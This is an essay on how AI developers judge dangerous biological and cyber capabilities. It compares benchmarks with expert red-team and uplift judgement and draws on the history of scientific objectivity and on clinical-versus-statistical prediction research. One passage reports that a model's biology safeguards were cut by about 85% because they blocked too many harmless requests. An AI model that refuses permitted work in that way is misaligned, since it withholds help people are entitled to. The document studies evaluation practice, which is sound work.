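# Benchmarks and expert red-team judgement in assessing dangerous AI capabilities

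## What dangerous-capability evaluations decide

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could contribute to large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon, attack computer systems or automate AI research. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, run these evaluations before release. The results help them decide which safeguards to add, which customers may use the model and, occasionally, whether to release it to the public at all. Nobody can determine what a model is capable of by reading its code. Torchbearer Community, a group that prepares citizens to discuss AI with politicians, explains in an introduction to the subject that engineers grow these systems through training instead of writing them line by line, so people discover a model's abilities afterwards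 by testing it.

### Capability thresholds

A test result changes what a developer does only if the developer has tied some action to it. Many large developers have done so by publishing capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they commit in advance to stronger safeguards or some other action. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, surveyed the twelve developers that had published such policies by April 2026 and described the policies as nested if-then commitments. A developer might limit access to verified users if a model crosses a lower threshold, and withhold the model from public release if it crosses a high one, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview over cybersecurity concerns.

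Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results.

CB-2 concerns a much stronger group of people. A model reaches it if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that currently limits the development of new weapons. In footnotes, Anthropic describes a team that might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes but lacks one of a small number of world-leading specialists, where "small" could mean hundreds. The weapon could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The model's contribution is judged against what the team could do with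 only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic (2026) adopted this wording in May to better match the danger it was worried about. The April version, which Zhang quotes, gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as its example of an attacker.

Once Anthropic treats a model as having CB-1 capabilities, it uses automated filters to screen conversations and block dangerous ones, exempts vetted users, rewards outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. For CB-2, it plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses, and plans to share the most worrying pathways with policymakers. These commitments have loosened. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.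 The 2026 policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company will not promise to follow alone.

Mistakes do harm in both directions. If evaluators miss a capability, attackers get a tool, and Zhang points out that the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can't be reversed. Safeguards also block legitimate users. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% because they stopped too many harmless requests, though it still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

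Both CB definitions describe what people could accomplish with the model, and neither contains a test score, so someone has to judge whether the evidence shows that a model meets them. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed the threshold. Its threshold for automated AI research comes closer to a number, since one way to meet it is a doubling in the rate of AI progress. But Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out an earlier form of this threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

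### Three kinds of evidence

Zhang sorts the evidence on weapons and hacking into automated assessments, expert red-teaming and uplift trials.

Most automated assessments are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by rules fixed in advance so that different models can be compared. LAB-Bench, for example, consists of more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on tasks such as reading the scientific literature, interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. Anyone with access to the models can repeat the test later or run it on a competitor's model. But an attacker would work with a model for weeks, getting stuck, asking again and changing plans, and Zhang notes that automated tests capture little of that back-and-forth.

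Expert red-teaming comes closer than benchmarks to assessing how much a model could help an attacker. Domain specialists probe the model in an open-ended way, often playing the attacker, and then judge how much help it could give. In June 2026 a panel from the consulting firm Deloitte did this for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic (2026) reports in the system card, the safety and capability document that accompanies a release, that the panel found the model more capable overall than Mythos Preview, more realistic and better at criticising its own work. A different panel, or the same one with more time and better tools, might have reached a different view.

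Uplift is how much better a person can do a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. An uplift trial measures this by giving the model to some participants and not to others. In a trial from March 2026 that Zhang describes, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley gave biosecurity knowledge tasks to novices. Those with access to several frontier models were about four times as accurate as those with only an internet search. Uplift trials are the most direct of the three methods because they measure the difference between people with and without the model, which is what the thresholds are about. Their results still depend on who takes part, for how long and on which tasks. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe their organisation's work as moving from testing whether a model knows biology towards testing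 whether it expands harmful biological capabilities.

The term "red-teaming" causes confusion because it can also mean trying to get around a model's guardrails, which is how Torchbearer Community uses it. That work tests the safeguards, while the specialists described above test the model's abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable and access to Mythos by application. Whether an attacker could bypass Fable's safeguards is a separate question from what the attacker could then do with the model. From here on, "expert red-teaming" means investigating the second question, which is about capability.

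The same distinction explains why evaluators prefer to test "helpful-only" models, versions from which the developer has removed the trained habit of refusing dangerous requests. A model that declines to answer a virology question gets no credit even if it knows the answer, so refusals lower the score below the model's real ability. An attacker who breaks the safeguards or steals the weights would not be limited by these refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that refusals tended to lower results in red-teaming, uplift trials and the automated CB-1 tests, and that the company therefore took several of the scores from a helpful-only version. This was an imperfect fix because that version came from an earlier point in training than the released model, and it still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks.

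Removing refusals is one part of elicitation, which covers the prompting, tools, computing budget and training that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. If evaluators put too little effort into elicitation, the model looks safer than it is.

### Who evaluates, and who decides

Developers run most dangerous-capability evaluations themselves, and Anthropic ran the majority of its September 2026 evaluations in-house. Developers also hire contractors such as Deloitte. Among outside organizations, SecureBio builds biology tests, and METR, a non-profit, focuses on how well models work autonomously and do AI research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tests that include RepliBench, which measures the separate skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet.

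Outside evaluators have limited independence because, as Torchbearer Community observes, they rely on the companies for access and timing and work under non-disclosure agreements. They do sometimes disagree with the companies in public. METR, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, judged that Anthropic's February 2026 report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. There may be no outside check at all on biology and chemistry. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* accepts Anthropic's verdict on CB-2 but objects that the company disclosed no third-party assessment of that model's chemical and biological capabilities. Outside opinions are also not binding, since Anthropic's policy leaves the final determination to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

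### Reliability and validity

Suppose a bathroom scale reads 64 kilograms every morning for someone who weighs 60. The scale is reliable, because reliability is how far a method gives the same result when someone repeats it or another person uses it. But the reading lacks validity as a measure of the person's weight. Validity is how far a result supports the claim drawn from it, so it always depends on the claim. The same scale could show whether the person had gained a kilogram since Monday, though even an accurate scale could not show whether they could run five kilometres.

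The September system card reports results from before and after Anthropic updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark on practical virology. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order although neither model had changed. Such shifts would matter a great deal for ranking the models, but Anthropic considers them meaningless for CB-1. That seems right, because all four scores are more than double the human experts' average.

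Human judges varied much more. Three chemists rated the uplift from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two found it comparable to the uplift from a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. Part of that gap may come from differences in the work rather than between the judges, since the chemists were rating attack scenarios they had developed themselves with the model.

Anthropic intends to retire, on grounds of validity, a benchmark that tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that pass DNA suppliers' screening. An automatic check scores the designs against five criteria, but it can reject sound approaches and accept ones that would fail, and running the test more often or more carefully would not fix that. Anthropic therefore doubts that a good score is much evidence that the designs would work in biology.

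### The argument from low scores to safety

For a couple of years, developers did not need very valid tests. Transformer's early 2025 article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* sets out the reasoning that allowed this: if a model cannot do dangerous things, it is safe to release. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that companies were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores to justify their releases.

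While models still failed tests of textbook biology, those failures were decent evidence that they would be little help in making a weapon. Textbook biology is nowhere near enough to make one, but an assistant that lacks even this knowledge is unlikely to be much help to someone trying. The test therefore did not have to resemble weapons work, as long as it was easier and the model failed it. The weak point was elicitation, since a capable model can fail a test that evaluators run badly. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic prompting techniques, though it thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

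Models then stopped failing these tests. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer by searching the web, came out in 2023, and models reached human level on it within a year. LAB-Bench appeared in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with roughly 79% for human experts with internet access. This process ends in what researchers call saturation, when models score so high that a test no longer distinguishes between them or rules out dangerous capabilities.

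A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, just as passing the written part of a driving test does not prove that someone can drive. But once a model outscores experts on a biology exam, its developer can no longer argue that it knows too little to be dangerous, and any other argument for its safety needs evidence from outside the exam.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that designs tests of safety measures, predicted in the Transformer article that arguments from inability would fail within a year. He was about half right. For CB-1, Anthropic has largely given up the argument and instead treats its recent models as having the capability, relying on safeguards to keep the risk low. For CB-2, it still argues that the model is not capable enough, but most of the support now comes from people who worked with the model and found that its original ideas were weak, its strategic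 judgement was poor, and it made errors that only an expert would catch.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. The biologists who red-teamed the same model gave it a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time. That is one step below a knowledgeable specialist and two below a world-leading one. The results are compatible, since answering hard questions about laboratory work differs from carrying a project through. But a company choosing safeguards needs one verdict, and the two results support different ones. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the next model also fell short of CB-2, but complained that the numbers keep rising and said Anthropic should make clear what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold. As long as nobody sets that number beforehand,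 the specialists' judgement prevails by default.

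## Mechanical objectivity and trained judgement in the history of science

Scientists had to choose between fixed procedures and experienced experts long before anyone tested an AI model. The historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison traced this choice over three centuries in *The Image of Objectivity* (1992) and the book *Objectivity* (2007). Their main evidence is scientific atlases, the illustrated reference books from which anatomists, botanists or astronomers learn what the objects of their field look like.

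No two livers are alike, so the maker of an anatomical atlas must first decide which one will represent the rest and whether the picture should include its flaws. Daston and Galison argue that scientists have made this choice in three different ways, and that objectivity in the modern sense is only one of them.

### Correcting the specimen

Bernhard Albinus, a professor of anatomy in Leiden, published an atlas of the human skeleton and muscles in 1747. Daston and Galison describe the trouble he took to make it accurate. He cleaned and reassembled a skeleton, then checked the position of its hips, ribs and collarbones against a very thin man who stood naked beside it. He then put up two grids, one about 4 feet from the skeleton and the other about 40 feet away, and had his artist copy the view square by square.

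The finished pictures nevertheless show an improved version of that skeleton. Albinus had chosen it because it was male, of medium height and well proportioned, and he corrected its remaining flaws, as a portrait painter leaves out a blemish. He saw no conflict between measuring the skeleton and correcting it, because he wanted to show the human skeleton in general and regarded any particular one as an approximation to it.

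Daston and Galison call this ideal truth-to-nature. Its followers worried that a single specimen or observation might be unrepresentative. Goethe, who sketched a "primal plant" that matched no real species, warned that what an observer sees depends on mood, light, weather and many other circumstances. They therefore relied on people who had examined enough cases to know which features were accidental. But those people's assumptions also shaped the pictures. Albinus assumed that a perfect skeleton was a man's, and his readers could not tell what he had observed from what he had corrected.

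### Worthington's splashes

*Objectivity* (2007) opens with Arthur Worthington, a British physicist who studied splashes. From the mid-1870s he let drops of mercury or milk fall in near-darkness and lit each one with a very short electric spark, which left an image on his eye just long enough for him to draw it. He explained the timing in an 1894 lecture, *The Splash of a Drop*. The apparatus released an ivory ball at the same moment as the drop, and the ball set off the spark by hitting a plate. When the ball had a foot to fall, lowering the plate by a quarter of an inch delayed the flash by about 0.0026 seconds. This let him follow a mercury splash through 30 stages that together took about a twentieth of a second.

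However, each stage showed a different drop. The drops stuck slightly to the glass that held them, so some were flattened and others stretched when they landed. Worthington therefore made many drawings of each stage and, guided by a theory of the splash, picked ones that formed a consistent sequence. He published symmetrical splashes and left out the lopsided ones, arguing that the same irregularity never occurred twice. He told his audience that the result was "not a mechanical record" but the work of "a fallible human historian".

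A few weeks before the lecture, Worthington and a colleague had finally photographed the splashes, using more sensitive plates and a much shorter spark. The photographs were less regular than the drawings. Worthington suspected that his mind had been full of "an ideal splash". Several times he had watched a splash while the camera recorded it and noted "quite regular", but the photograph showed otherwise. When he flashed an irregular photograph on a screen, most people reported seeing a symmetrical star. He thought they noticed a part where the rays were evenly spaced and filled in the rest from imagination. He also acknowledged that the darkness needed for photography made it harder to see well.

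Daston and Galison treat Worthington's change of mind as a symbol of a wider turn to mechanical objectivity, the ideal of letting an instrument or fixed procedure produce the result while the observer holds back. They describe the photographs as a shock to him, but he sounds calmer in the lecture, where he says the photographs confirm the drawings in many details and have so far revealed few new points. When he calls some of them "objective views", he is distinguishing them from shadow photographs, which show only a drop's outline, rather than from subjective drawings. Still, he had discarded drawings that didn't fit, and he had found that his own eye made the same correction without his noticing.

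### What restraint cost

Otto Funke, a physiologist in Leipzig, went further than Worthington. In the 1850s he compiled an atlas of his microscope drawings of crystals from blood and other bodily fluids. Galison (2014), in *Scientific Forms of Sight*, reports that Funke knew the yellow rim in his field of view came from the lens. He drew it anyway, and said he reproduced "even the deceptions".

Funke's generation feared that a scientist who removed the distortions he knew about might also remove whatever contradicted his theory, perhaps without realising it. According to Daston and Galison, nineteenth-century atlas makers saw this as a temptation they had a moral duty to resist, and they admired machines partly because a machine has no theory to protect. The pathologist Rudolf Virchow admitted in 1877 that after thirty years of trying to rid himself of subjective views, he kept finding more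 of them.

The fear that scientists would distort pictures to fit their theories was reasonable. When Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal shared the Nobel Prize in 1906, Golgi presented drawings of nerve tissue that he described as prepared "according to nature" and yet simpler than nature. He believed that the brain was a single connected net, and he drew it that way. Cajal, who believed that it consisted of separate cells, later said he had felt almost physically sick as he watched. Cajal's view won, so Golgi's theory had made his drawings less accurate.

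But restraint also had drawbacks. An atlas is supposed to show what is typical, and a faithful picture of one specimen does that badly because it includes the specimen's accidental features and the faults of the lens. Mechanical objectivity also did not help atlas makers choose the specimen. Daston and Galison write that late-nineteenth-century atlas makers still had to choose, as Albinus had, but now did so anxiously.

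### Training the eye

By the middle of the twentieth century, some scientists thought that leaving images unaltered could be dangerous. Gerhart Schwartz and Charles Golthamer, who published an atlas of skull X-rays in the 1960s, argued that keeping an image natural could make it less realistic. An exact reproduction could hide a critical lesion among its surroundings, so they modified the pictures to make it stand out. Albinus had also departed from exact reproduction, but Galison points out that he did so to show the perfect skeleton, whereas a radiologist needs to find the tumour in a particular patient's skull.

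The lunar cartographer V. A. Firsoff made a similar case for drawn maps of the moon. Shadows and reflections change with the angle of the sun, so a single photograph can mislead, while an artist who has studied many photographs can allow for the changes. Robert Howard and colleagues, who mapped the sun's magnetic fields, said openly that a certain "subjectivity" was necessary to remove the distortions their instruments produced.

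Daston and Galison call this third ideal trained judgement, in which a practised expert interprets what a procedure alone cannot. One of their examples is Frederic and Erna Gibbs's *Atlas of Electroencephalography* (1941), a collection of brain-wave recordings. An electroencephalograph draws its traces automatically, without relying on an artist's imagination, but a doctor still has to decide whether a trace shows epilepsy. The Gibbses wanted to train readers to recognise the patterns at a glance. They argued that a practised eye takes in many features together and often separates patterns better than any single numerical index can, although they also recommended using indices wherever possible. Their argument could not by itself settle whether experts or formulas perform better, which later researchers tested by comparing the two directly.

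Trained judgement was supposed to be learnable. Albinus's ideal required a sage, but anyone who studied enough recordings could hope to read them as the Gibbses did. But people without the training could not check a reading. If two experienced readers disagreed, a patient had little to go on except their reputations.

### Doubts about the periods

The three ideals do not divide neatly by century. In 1733, the English anatomist William Cheselden had his artists use a camera obscura, which projects an image for tracing, and then corrected their work himself. William Hunter's 1774 atlas of the pregnant womb offered portraits of individual bodies, each drawn "exactly as it was seen", more than sixty years before practical photography. Daston and Galison argue, however, that neither man was afraid of his own judgement. Hunter preferred portraits partly because he found them elegant, and he conceded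 that a composite could be more precise. On this view, the nineteenth century introduced a new motive for the existing practice of faithful copying.

Motives are harder to date than techniques, and other historians have found the nineteenth century less uniform, describing people who did not hand authority over to machines. Jennifer Tucker's *Nature Exposed* (2005) showed that Victorians often wanted to know who had taken a scientific photograph, and how, before they believed it. Omar Nasim's *Observing by Hand* (2013) follows astronomers who built up drawings of nebulae over many nights and treated drawing as a way to observe carefully.

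Galison concedes part of this. In his chapter of Padovani, Richardson and Tsou's *Objectivity in Science* (2015), he introduces his summary of the three periods with the word "oversimplifying" and says that mechanical objectivity supplemented truth-to-nature without eliminating it. Ian Hacking, a philosopher who contributed to the same volume, preferred to ask what could go wrong in a particular inquiry rather than argue about objectivity in general. The categories seem most useful for answering Hacking's question. They are only a rough chronology, but they distinguish three worries that scientists can have at the same time: an unrepresentative specimen, a biased observer, and a procedure that reproduces its own faults.

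### Know-how that instructions leave out

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued that experts usually can't state everything behind a judgement, which makes it hard to turn the judgement into a procedure for someone else to follow. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the observation that people know more than they can tell. Most people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd but could not write a description that would let a stranger do it. His other well-known example is the cyclist, who stays upright by steering into a fall without knowing the rule that relates the curve to the speed. Teaching a beginner the formula wouldn't help much, because nobody can work it out while riding. Polanyi called such know-how tacit knowledge.

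Around 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new carbon dioxide laser, the TEA laser, that worked with gas at atmospheric pressure. Several British laboratories tried to build their own, and the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the people involved. He reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that none of them had succeeded from published articles or other written instructions alone. Those who got a laser to work had been in touch with someone who already had a working one, through visits, telephone calls or a move from one laboratory to another. Talking to a well-informed person who had never built one was not enough.

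Some of this happened because scientists sometimes kept details from their competitors. But builders also failed to pass on things they did not know were important. Certain wires had to be short, for example, but circuit diagrams don't show wire length. Once people understood that the length mattered, they could write it down. Collins's case shows that the people writing instructions may not know what they have left out, and that nobody finds out until a newcomer tries to follow them. It doesn't show that instructions must always fail. The study covered a small number of laboratories and one device, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

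### Why outsiders ask for numbers

Many institutions make experts follow written rules, even though experts may know things they can't write down. Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that rules and numbers replace expert judgement where outsiders distrust the experts, whether or not the numbers are more accurate. He restated the argument in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), writing that tacit knowledge works best in close-knit groups whose members trust one another, while explicit rules can persuade people who have never met the expert.

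In his tax example, a body of wise "accountant-kings" who looked at each citizen's circumstances might well set fairer taxes than the code does. But citizens would soon suspect them of favouritism, so governments write thousands of pages of rules instead. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that standard figures often misled investors and needed professional interpretation. They may have been right, but regulators feared that investors would lose confidence, and the profession had to standardise its accounts.

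British actuaries faced similar pressure in the nineteenth century and resisted it. Politicians wanted published rules by which anyone could tell whether a life insurance company was sound. The actuaries replied that this took the judgement of an experienced professional, and they largely kept their discretion. Unlike the accountants, they were a small group with high standing. The French state engineers Porter describes were also secure, having come through elite schools into a prestigious state corps. Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024) mentions their part in deciding which railways to fund. They calculated costs and benefits constantly, but could treat the results as an aid to judgement because few people could overrule them.

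According to Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways, had little need for standard methods early in the twentieth century, when people usually accepted its figures on its authority. A 1936 law then required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs. Electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business, sent representatives to hearings to ask how the Corps had estimated future freight or chosen an interest rate. They won few of these disputes, but Porter argues that their questions made it very hard for the Corps to rely on its own discretion.

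Rival agencies caused even more trouble. The Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to dam the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice was to depend on whether the benefits were mainly flood control or irrigation, but the agencies measured benefits differently and reached contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. The government responded by pushing for uniform methods and bringing in economists to apply them.

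The figures were still not neutral. Surfing Complexity notes that officials continued to negotiate over what counted as a benefit, and that assessments shifted with the politics. Yet unwritten judgement also failed seriously. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts American regulation with the closed and informal British style. It blames the "mad cow" epidemic largely on the complacency of the British government, which had not even created a database of affected herds. Rules can require officials to keep records that other people can inspect, though they can't guarantee good judgement.

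### How far the history fits AI evaluation

None of these works deals with tests of dangerous AI capabilities, so the parallels are inferences from them, and they hold only in part.

Once a benchmark's questions and answer key exist, a grader who hopes that the model is safe can't change the score. In this respect, a benchmark is more like a double-blind clinical trial, which Daston and Galison list among science's other defences against subjectivity, than like a photograph. But the scoring doesn't restrain the people who wrote the questions. They decided which parts of biology to include, which answers to accept and how hard to make the test, much as Albinus decided which skeleton to draw.

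The known faults of the DNA-design test that Anthropic intends to retire resemble Funke's yellow rim. Funke's readers could see the rim and ignore it, but someone who sees only the test's final score can't tell which part of it is an artefact.

Expert red-teamers lack a kind of training that the Gibbses' readers had. Someone learning to read brain waves could study hundreds of recordings from patients whose condition doctors already knew. The biologists and chemists who probe an AI model have long training in their subjects, but they can't learn to rate uplift in the same way, because nobody has a collection of models that did and did not enable an attack. This may be one reason why the three chemists who assessed Mythos 5.1 disagreed so widely.

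Porter's argument applies most directly to the developers. A company that profits from releasing a model has an interest in finding it safe, and the public needs to trust it more to accept its experts' opinion that the model is not very impressive than to accept a test score. A distrusted developer therefore has the reason Porter describes to prefer numbers. Yet for CB-2 Anthropic has moved towards expert opinion, which it can do because it answers to nobody else for the decision. In that respect it is more like the Corps of Engineers before 1940 than after. Mowshowitz's request for a number fixed in advance and METR's published disagreements resemble the challenges that the railways and electricity companies made, but with far less power behind them. If critics gained that power, Porter's history suggests that developers would adopt common tests they could defend in public, though these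 might not be the tests that best measure the danger.

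## Studies that set formulas against experts

Frederic and Erna Gibbs believed that a practised eye often beats a numerical index. Social scientists had begun testing beliefs like this in the 1920s, mostly on predictions about people, and the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered the results in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He asked whether a professional or a formula better predicts what a person will do when both work from the same information about that person.

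Meehl studied how people combine information rather than what kind they collect. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish a clinical method, in which somebody thinks the case over informally, perhaps with colleagues, from a mechanical method, in which a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer. An equation can even include an interviewer's impression if the interviewer records it as a rating. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, stresses that Meehl compared the two methods only on questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

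The earliest study he found came from the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. Burgess listed 21 factors, including age, type of offence and past employment. He gave each man a point for every factor in his favour and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

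Burgess also compared his method with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 86% for Burgess's rule. When they expected a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 51% for the rule. The rule roughly matched the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction, but that was a different psychiatrist each time. The rule also produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could say they were uncertain.

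Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

### The 136 studies

In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis comparing human and mechanical predictions. They pooled the results of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, and left out non-human outcomes such as horse races and the weather. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate. The mechanical method clearly won in 63 studies (46%) and the humans in 8 (6%). The other 65 (48%) counted as close, which could include a lead of a few percentage points for either side.

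Formulas had their widest leads over experts on tasks ranging from diagnosing throat infections to predicting suicide attempts and college grades, but they too were often wrong. Kahneman and Klein point out that most of the studies involved noisy or very complex situations, in which nobody could predict well and the formulas made fewer mistakes.

Later reviews found the same pattern. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues examined 48 predictions in 2006 and found that formulas were more accurate in 52% and clinicians in 10%. More recently, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* pooled 31 studies that directly compared risk-assessment tools with unstructured judgement about who would offend. The tools predicted better across 45,673 judgements.

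### Why crude formulas do well

A 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg suggests one reason formulas can outperform experts. He asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he estimated how much weight they seemed to give each of the test's 11 scales, then applied those weights to new cases. The resulting formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. They contained no medical knowledge beyond the clinicians' own habits, but applied those habits the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people lose a good deal of accuracy because their judgements vary so much from one occasion to the next.

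The psychologist Robyn Dawes went further in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979). A "proper" linear model weights its variables to best predict the outcome, while an "improper" one sets the weights more crudely, for example by making them all equal. Dawes presented evidence that even improper models beat clinical intuition at predicting one number from others, and that equal weights work well.

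One of Dawes's examples predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting the number of times they argue from the number of times they have sex. A positive score predicts that they are happy, and a negative score predicts that they are not. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, gives the results from a colleague of Dawes's. All 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued, so the formula was right about 40 of the 42. The sample was small, as were those of the later studies that agreed with it.

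Equal weights can do well because weights fitted to past cases also reflect chance patterns in them, especially when there are few cases. But somebody still has to choose the variables. Dawes's formula depends on knowing that sex and arguments both matter, and in which direction.

Recht argues that the rules of Meehl's contest favoured formulas over experts from the start, because they judge both sides by their average success. Suppose 100 parolees have identical records and 30 of them reoffend. A forecaster who has only the record must give all of them the same probability, p. The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened (1 for reoffending, 0 for not), so lower is better. The average score is 0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p², which is lowest, at 0.21, when p is 0.3. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. The best forecast is therefore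 the rate at which people with that record reoffend, and counting past cases is a good way to estimate it as long as the future resembles the past. Recht shows that under any rule that judges forecasts by their average success, the best prediction depends only on that rate.

### The broken leg

This argument may not apply when an expert knows something that isn't in the record. In Meehl's example, a table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but anyone who knows that he has a broken leg this week should ignore the table.

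Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes notice such things. He replied that anyone can count how often clinicians are right when they claim to have found an exception, and that they should stop overruling the table if it does better in those cases.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm there estimates whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested for a new crime and recommends release or detention, but judges often override it. The researchers compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

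The researchers could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so they could use the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. They had no more experience than the other judges, and they overrode it about as often and for similar-looking defendants.

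The better and worse judges seem to have differed in which extra facts they used. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail. Some experts can evidently recognise when an unusual fact justifies overruling a formula, but most of these judges saw exceptions where there were none.

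Angelova and colleagues cite a similar result for hiring, where managers who often overrode the recommendations hired worse employees. They also cite, as a possible exception, a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

### When intuition deserves trust

Klein had spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition works. He and his colleagues found that fire commanders usually considered only one plan, checked it by imagining how it would play out, and changed it if they foresaw trouble. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing an infection before the blood test came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but interviews about particular cases revealed the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

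As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Feedback from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling didn't go away.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree when they wrote about expertise together, but they agreed on when intuition deserves trust. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and people need long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Strong confidence is not good evidence that either condition holds.

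Fire commanders and neonatal nurses meet both conditions. A burning building usually shows warning signs before it collapses, and commanders soon find out whether they read them correctly. Long-term political forecasters do not meet the first condition. Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for about fifteen years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to long-term political events being unpredictable for anyone.

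Feedback can badly mislead an expert. An early twentieth-century doctor often had a feeling about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions kept coming true.

James Shanteau's 1992 review of the professions fits the same pattern. He found expertise in livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors, among others. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. Nurses, doctors and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud much less well. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal among professionals, who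 often don't know where their own skill ends.

### Whether the results transfer to AI models

Recht distinguishes actuarial rules, which are based on how often something happened in the past, from the broader class of mechanical rules, which only have to be explicit. The income limit for a tax credit, for example, is mechanical but doesn't predict anything. Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 60% on a virology test. Like the formulas that outperform experts in these studies, this rule is simple and doesn't depend on anyone's mood. But it is closer to the income limit than to Burgess's parole scores, because nobody derived the 60% threshold from how often models with such scores had enabled attacks.

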